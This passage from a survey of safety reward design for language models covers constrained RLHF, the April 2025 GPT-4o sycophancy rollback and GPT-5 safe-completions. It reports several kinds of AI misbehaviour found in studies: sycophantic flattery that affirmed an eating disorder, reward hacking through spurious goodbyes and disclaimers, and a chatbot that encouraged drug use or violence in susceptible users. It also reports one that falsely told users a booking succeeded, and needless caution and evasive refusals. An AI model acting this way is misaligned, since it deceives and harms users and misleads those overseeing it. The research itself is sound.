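| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, yet the same cost model rated 9 per cent of its answers unsafe. Very safe answers had compensated for the unsafe ones in the average. The rectified method reduced harm further and kept more helpfulness, probably because it gives no extra reward for making a safe answer safer. Under Safe RLHF, moving an answer from −1 to −10 adds 9λ to the reward, so the model can gain reward by being needlessly cautious. GPT-4's figures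 are the better guide to the size of the effect, because the rectified model was trained against the cost model that produced the other column. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the rectified model's answers unsafe.

A penalty that never falls also makes the method depend more on an accurate cost model. If the cost model keeps scoring a harmless answer as harmful, λ keeps growing until it reaches the cap.

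### Testing the limit on new prompts

A model may meet its limit on the training prompts and break it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting aside part of the prompts for a final test. During training, they add a margin to the average cost, which depends on how widely the costs vary, so that the model aims for something stricter than the actual limit. Afterwards they compute an upper bound on the average cost from the reserved prompts:

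average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the designer accepts a 10 per cent chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit, t is about 1.3. The algorithm returns the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost on the test is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 6. With 400 test answers, the bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 0.3 = −0.12, and the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound is −0.5 + 1.29 × 0.6 = +0.27, and the same model fails because there are too few answers to be confident that its average cost is below the limit.

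In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 successes in a row would have a probability of only about 4 per cent, so the method appears to be at least as reliable as required. In one trial at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, it met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The extra caution did not make the answers less useful. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts and judged the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged that answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

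The guarantee applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which people trying to misuse a model will not do. And it applies to the cost model's scores, which may not match actual harm. The scores are less closely tied to harm than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that set a cost of zero at the border between safe and unsafe answers.

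### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier and maximise

R − λ × max(C − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only while the average cost is above the limit. For the cleaning robot with a 10 per cent limit, take λ = 5. Always breaking the vase scores 4 − 5 × 0.9 = −0.5, never breaking it scores 2, and breaking it in exactly 10 per cent of runs scores 2.2. Any λ above 2 gives the same best policy, so the designer needs only a weight that is large enough. With an ordinary weighted sum, a weight of 5 would stop the robot from ever breaking the vase, at the price of the extra 0.2 points that the limit allows.

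Pandit and colleagues proved a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit under such a penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, for instance, breaking the limit can gain the agent at most 10 points, so with λ = 100 the best policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. The bound is useful in theory, but in their experiments they chose a moderate λ by trial, without using the largest possible reward, so it gives little assurance about the models they trained.

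They also object to the way Safe RLHF trains its cost model. A prompt with k answers gives k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. The comparisons may then push a safe answer's cost above zero because other answers were safer. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model also reacts to alarming words. For example, it flagged an answer that told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It classed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model as safe, though experts judged at least 714 to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, whose Safe RLHF cost model classed 91 per cent of a similar model's answers to other prompts as safe. The choice of prompts, or the way Pandit and colleagues applied the cost model, may explain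 much of the difference.

Their own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. In 1,172 comparisons judged by people, the new system's answer was less harmful in 677 and more harmful in 455. It was more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. On 120 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the new system gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98, although the new system's own cost model classified these answers. The new system changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons can't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

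Pandit and colleagues state that they limit harm on average, not in each answer. They average first and then cut off the result at the limit, whereas Peng and colleagues cut off each answer's harm score before averaging. There is less danger of very safe answers offsetting harmful ones with Pandit and colleagues' classifier, because its scores run from 0 to 1 and so a safe answer can't contribute a large negative number.

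### Limits on the worst answers and on rates of harm

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to replace the average cost with a measure closer to what a designer cares about. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of a model's costs before and after training. They rank each model's answers from least to most harmful, compare the two lists rank by rank, and require the total improvement to reach a set amount. The designer can give more weight to improvements among the most harmful answers.

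The results depended on the weighting. With equal weights, 92 per cent of answers were safe according to the cost model, no better than Safe RLHF's 93 per cent. This makes sense because equal weights count an improvement among already safe answers as much as one among the worst, and the method doesn't subtract for ranks at which the new model is more harmful. When only the most harmful answers counted, 97 per cent were safe, yet the average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, which is good evidence that the average was the wrong thing to limit. This version also scored lower on helpfulness, though some milder weightings reached 96 per cent without a loss. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the advantage was small. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its answers won 29 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF's, lost 25 per cent and tied in the rest.

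Other researchers limit how often violations occur. Girgis and colleagues assign a cost of 1 when the agent violates a rule and 0 when it doesn't, so the average cost is the share of runs with a violation, and a limit of 0.01 allows one such run in a hundred. Designers can understand this limit without knowing a cost model's scale. An extremely safe answer no longer counts for more than a safe one, but a rate also treats all violations alike, however serious. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar adjustable multiplier, instead of a hand-tuned fixed weight, for robots that act on images and instructions.

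A limit on a rate works only if the scorer measures the rate accurately. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads text and images, with limits of 10 per cent each on harmful help and on refusals of harmless requests. Each limit had its own multiplier. The scorer, a language model not trained for the purpose, was good at ranking answers but overestimated refusals. On harmless requests, its average estimate was 18 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent.

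An adjustable multiplier settles where the *reported* rate equals the limit, so the true rate ends up at the limit minus the scorer's error. Here the limit was 10 per cent and the error was 16 points, so the true rate would have had to be −6 per cent, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, although it already refused hardly any harmless requests. This pressure worked against the limit on harm. On 1,037 prompts designed to draw out harmful help, the model gave such help 7.6 per cent of the time, not much better than the 8.9 per cent of a model trained without limits.

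Han then used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the rates used to adjust the multipliers. The refusal multiplier stayed near zero, and harmful help fell to 4.8 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent on a test of 100 prompts, but were at most 2 per cent on a set of 400.

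## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a second reward that weakened the first

Safe RLHF deliberately shifts weight between two rewards. OpenAI seems to have done this by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

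The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Sycophancy is the field's word for excessive agreement and flattery. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells from Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

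By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the tests missed it

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model's behaviour discourage it.

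OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials compare models by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well in them whether or not its answers are good for anyone, so the trial couldn't be an independent check on the new reward.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt "slightly off". They worried more about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

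### How a small reward can reverse a ranking

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and their relative weights shape how the models behave. OpenAI says the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to resign tomorrow and put all their savings into an untested product. A candid answer points out the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The primary reward scores the candid answer 7 and the flattering one 5, while the thumbs reward scores them 4 and 9. Suppose the update adds the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.3, and another change cuts the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.7.

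| Total reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Primary + 0.3 × thumbs | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 × primary | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 × primary + 0.3 × thumbs | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one only when both changes are made. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. A reward can also lose influence when its weight stays the same, for example because of how training normalises several rewards.

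Once the flattering answer is ahead, further training makes it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the usual training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

e^(β × reward)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β (beta) measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. With β = 1 the model ends up agreeing 40 per cent of the time, and with β = 2, 65 per cent. If agreement scored 1 point less, training with β = 1 would cut it to 8 per cent. The same training procedure can therefore restrain sycophancy or increase it, depending on which kind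 of answer earns more.

### What remains uncertain

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update was sycophantic and that the release process missed it. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Besides the thumbs reward, the update included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. OpenAI didn't publish the model's weights or the results of training it without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell whether that reward would have caused the problem by itself.

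The two posts are also hard to reconcile on whether the use of thumbs ratings was new. In the first, OpenAI described the ratings as part of how it already taught its models, but in the second it described them as an additional reward that came with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

ChatGPT's memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made it worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted agreement only when it was inappropriate because the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every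 model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the tests used explicit, made-up profiles, they don't show how much ChatGPT's memory mattered in April 2025.

### Approval and welfare

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both how much people liked a chatbot's answers and how the answers affected their judgement. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.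 In another experiment, 804 people read answers about an imagined conflict. Those who read sycophantic answers felt 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

These are stated intentions, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. Still, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so the user approved of advice that left out someone with a stake in it. In the 2026 *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

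Real ratings follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

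The ratings differed where there were signs that harm had already happened. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with regret, gave fewer thumbs-ups than average, while those who had adopted a false belief gave more. This is a serious problem for thumbs data as a measure of welfare, because people who hold a false belief don't usually know it is false. The study is observational, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer.

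### Experiments on training for approval

The closest published test of OpenAI's explanation comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, then used the prediction as a reward. They trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on this reward, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

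| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although nobody lowered its weight, and OpenAI believes the same thing happened to its primary reward. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The mechanism differed slightly from the one in the invented example, because each reward had its own set of prompts and no answer received a sum of all three. Han and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to competition for a fixed amount of training.

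The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply.

Users can also approve of things much worse than a premature goodbye. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The experiment shows that such users can be rare and still teach a model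 to harm them, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to behave this way.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

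Third-party ratings appear to be less of a problem than user ratings, but they don't reliably prevent sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, publicly available preference models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that using it barely changed the rate of disempowering answers.

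The human data behind such models favours agreement only slightly. In three public datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when the user's moral claim was wrong, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in a dataset built to capture diverse values. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on where the ratings come from, and the ratings OpenAI had added came from users.

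A reward for kindness can have the same flaw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. They then trained a small model with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for models trained to show its opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. The effect is modest, but a designer who wanted a care term could easily write instructions like these and end up rewarding the model for validating users.

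### What OpenAI changed

Most of the changes OpenAI announced were to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, and planned to let volunteers try updates early and to publish fuller notes on each one. The new tests should catch a model that flatters everyone, as this one did, but may miss one that flatters only a few users. When Williams and colleagues trained models with a group of users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible, the models scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

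OpenAI said less about the reward itself. It planned to train the model away from sycophancy and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a first reaction, though a user who has come to believe something false may stay satisfied for a long time. OpenAI also promised more personalisation. This gives users more control but, judging by the experiments with user profiles, may bring back some of the model's excessive agreement with users.

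Two proposals deal with the reward more directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that keeps training from making such agreement more common. In the example where agreement scored 1 point too much, the penalty is 1 point, which holds agreement at its original 20 per cent. They did not train a model with this penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Han and colleagues suggest making the reward for hearts conditional on a high helpfulness score, which would make it a gated reward, but they haven't tested this either. If the thumbs reward in the invented example counted only for answers that earn at least 6 points on the primary reward, the candid answer would keep its total of 6.1 and the flattering one would drop from 6.2 to 3.5.

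## GPT-5 safe-completions: multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI seems to have let one reward outweigh another in April 2025. For the safety training of GPT-5, released that August, it multiplied the safety and helpfulness rewards instead of adding them.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this method and the refusal training it replaced. A model trained on refusals judges whether a request is acceptable, then either complies in full or declines. This works for openly malicious requests but not for dual-use ones, where the same information could serve an honest purpose or a harmful one. For example, given two prompts for the same technical details, OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The details are equally dangerous in both cases, so Yuan and colleagues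 based the new training on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions that a thief could follow. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information is general.

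### Two scores between 0 and 1

Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates example answers by another model that had the relevant policy in front of it. Those answers either meet the request directly, stay at a general and harmless level, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns

r = h × s

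The safety score s is 1 if the answer complies fully with the policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation. Borderline answers and minor violations score in between. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's underlying well-being and goals, for instance by suggesting a safer way to get the same result or by explaining a refusal clearly.

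The safety score is a care term to the extent that OpenAI's policy tracks harm to people. Indirect helpfulness adds a second kind of care, for the user, to what would otherwise be the task reward. Unlike a thumbs-up from the user, it can reward an answer the user did not want to hear. But the models that assign the two scores receive only the prompt and the final answer, with no information about how the user fares afterwards.

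### Product and sum

Suppose a user has to reach a wedding 14 hours away and asks for a plan to drive through the night without stopping. The chatbot could provide the plan, refuse without explanation, or suggest that the user share the driving or take a night train. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | h | s | h + s | h + 0.3 × s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop driving plan | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
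| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Safe redirection | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The redirection receives the highest reward under both the product and the equally weighted sum. If the care weight in the sum falls below 0.4, however, the dangerous plan receives the highest reward. Under the product, that plan receives no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal receives 69 per cent of the redirection's reward under the equal sum but only 17 per cent under the product, so training on the product gives a model a stronger incentive to offer something useful.

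A model trained on a sum can earn the easy part of the reward and neglect the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, calls such a sum "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with rewarding short answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, they trained models on a task reward plus a weighted score for brevity. At every weight they tried, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered. Multiplying the two scores avoided this. Raising the brevity score by 0.1 in a sum always adds the same amount, even to a wrong answer, whereas in a product it adds 0.1 times the task reward, so an answer with no task reward gains nothing by being short. The experiments did not involve safety, but the same arithmetic applies to h and s.

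The product also gives safety little weight when an answer is useless. An abusive reply with h = 0 and s = 0 gets the same reward as a harmless but useless one with h = 0 and s = 1. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stepped reward that avoids this. An unsafe answer gets −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe and friendly one 2.5, so every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one. But a trivial lapse then gets the same penalty as a grave one. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the quality of reasoning, keeps its penalty factors above zero so that no single factor can wipe out the product. For a severe safety violation, though, reducing the reward to zero is intended.

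### Why the product is not a strict limit

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter post for the public, presents the method as making the model as helpful as possible within a safety constraint. The formula does not guarantee that. Suppose the chatbot supplies the overnight driving plan with one short rest added, and the answer scores h = 1 and s = 0.7. Its reward is 0.70, higher than the redirection's 0.60. With h = 1, the plan earns more than the redirection at any safety score above 0.6.

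The product therefore still trades safety for helpfulness, at a rate that is easy to overlook because the formula has no visible weight. A designer can add one as an exponent:

r = h × sʷ

With w = 2, the plan with one rest scores 0.49, which is less than the redirection. OpenAI's formula is the case w = 1. A higher exponent penalizes partial violations more, but no finite exponent rules them out. Safe RLHF does set a limit, but only on the average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. The product prevents this because s can't exceed 1.

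How much harm the product of safety and helpfulness allows in practice depends on which violations the scorers place in the middle of the safety scale. If only minor violations score 0.7, as OpenAI intends, a model trained this way should sometimes commit minor violations but seldom serious ones.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The better-controlled one used two models built like OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, non-safety training data and amount of safety training. The second compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training can't explain all the differences in their results.

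The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times, and automatic graders judged the answers. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

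The graders scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised scores slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model that learns to explain its refusals scores higher almost by definition. This change helps someone with an innocent reason for asking, but it is worth little if the user wanted to do harm.

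Human reviewers are a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
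| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when weighing safety and helpfulness together. In the controlled pair, the safety gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and the helpfulness gain is large. This evidence suggests that the new training made the model more useful without making it more dangerous overall.

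Its failures were also milder. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was 33 per cent lower with safe-completion training than with refusal training in the controlled pair, and 50 per cent lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, automatic graders considered the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Because the graders' percentages cover only unsafe answers, a model's figure could improve just because it produced many more trivial failures. The reviewers' figures don't have this problem because they are based on all answers.

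On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the one trained on refusals. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. Multiplying safety (s) by helpfulness (h) may have caused them. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 earns a reward of 0.1, while an answer that reveals a little unsafe information, with s = 0.7 and h = 0.5, earns 0.35. Redirections carry a related risk because the suggested alternative may itself contain unsafe content. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens when they steer a model towards redirections without retraining it.

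These experiments support the method as a whole, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying h by s. The safe-completion model differed from the model it was compared with in its example answers as well as its reward, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a third model on the sum of h and s.

### Harms outside the tested categories

The prompts in OpenAI's comparison covered illicit behaviour, hate, erotic content and sensitive information, but not self-harm or emotional distress, where the person at risk is usually the user. In October 2025, Futurism reported tests in this area by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a safety group. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, and the older GPT-4o to 52. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the group concluded that safe-completion prevents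 unsafe answers less well than refusal did. The test is weak evidence for this, because a gap of 11 prompts could be chance and the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

OpenAI's figures are better evidence of a problem. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, that taught ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help. On a set of deliberately hard tests, where 1 is a perfect score, the August version of GPT-5 scored only 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. The results show that safe-completion training had left a large gap, though not how often the August version failed its users, because the test cases are much harder than ordinary conversations. If the policy or the scorer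 misses a kind of harm, the safety score s stays at 1 and the reward is just the helpfulness score h.

### Making losses count for more than gains

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln h + ln s, in which a change in either score matters more the lower that score is. Other researchers have built this property directly into sums, which also lets them use negative scores.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, started from the maximin rule, which picks the action whose lowest score is highest and ignores everything else. Their softer versions transform each score and then add the results. The most successful, which they call SFELLA, uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

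f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The table compares this function with their three alternatives and a plain sum. In each row, an action gains 10 on the task and loses 2 on safety, while doing nothing scores 0.

| Method | Formula | Task gain | Safety loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x | 10.00 | −2.00 | 8.00 |
| SFELLA | As above | 2.40 | −6.39 | −3.99 |
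| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | 1.00 | −6.39 | −5.39 |
| LELA | 1 − e^(−x) + x | 11.00 | −8.39 | 2.61 |
| SEBA | x for the task, −x² for safety | 10.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 |

With SFELLA or ELA, the agent scores higher by doing nothing. With ELA, task gains beyond about 1 add almost nothing to the score, so the agent has little incentive to do its job well.

Smith and colleagues applied the functions to the agent's estimates of future reward when it chose an action. They used four gridworlds in which the agent could break bottles, leave bottles lying around, push a box into a corner or leave doors open. They mainly compared the functions with a method that first secures a set level of safety and only then pursues the task. The figures below are average scores over 5,000 learning episodes, with safety weighted 10 to 50 times as heavily as the task.

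| World | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | Safety threshold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −0.47 | −0.48 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Box | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

SFELLA did much better than the threshold method with breakable bottles and much worse with the box. After learning, the best of the new functions and the threshold method performed almost equally, so the advantage with breakable bottles came from balancing the two objectives better during learning. This matters if the agent learns where real bottles break.

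SFELLA has no explicit care weight, but the designer still has to choose the scale of the scores, which acts as one. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety scores by 10, SFELLA's result in the box world rose from −10.29 to 10.92. When they multiplied the safety scores by 100, its result with breakable bottles fell from 6.54 to −3.49.

What the function transforms also matters. SFELLA lost its advantage with breakable bottles when Smith and colleagues applied it to each reward as it arrived instead of to the estimates. When applied to each reward, an exponential penalizes one large loss far more than several small losses with the same total. Ten separate losses of 1 add up to about −17 after the transformation, while a single loss of 10 becomes about −22,000. If the agent adds up the losses before transforming them, both cases come to about −22,000.

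### The same idea in a language model

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their function from economics. The Inada conditions are standard assumptions about how much a person benefits from more of some good: bread is worth a great deal to somebody who is starving and very little to somebody with a full larder. The version that worked best in their tests is

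new score = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

new score = β × (r − τ) otherwise

where r is the original score, τ (tau) is the level that counts as satisfactory, and β sets the penalty for falling short of it. They chose τ = 0 and β = 2 and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for both. A plain sum gives each of them 2. After the transformation, the first gets 4 − 4 = 0 and the second 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, so the harmful answer clearly loses.

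They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, with this reward and with the plain sum, and had a language model compare the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. Ties made up 55 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, so it won about 34 per cent of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11 per cent. The plain sum also led to reward hacking, in which the model added disclaimers that made its answers seem harmless and smiley faces that made them seem helpful.

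Maura-Rivero and colleagues then tested each half of the transformation separately. With only the doubled penalty, the model's win rate was 65 per cent on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness, almost the same average as before. With only the logarithm, the model dodged questions and its win rate on helpfulness was just 7 per cent. This is odd, because the logarithm reduces the reward for being more harmless than necessary, which should discourage evasive answers.

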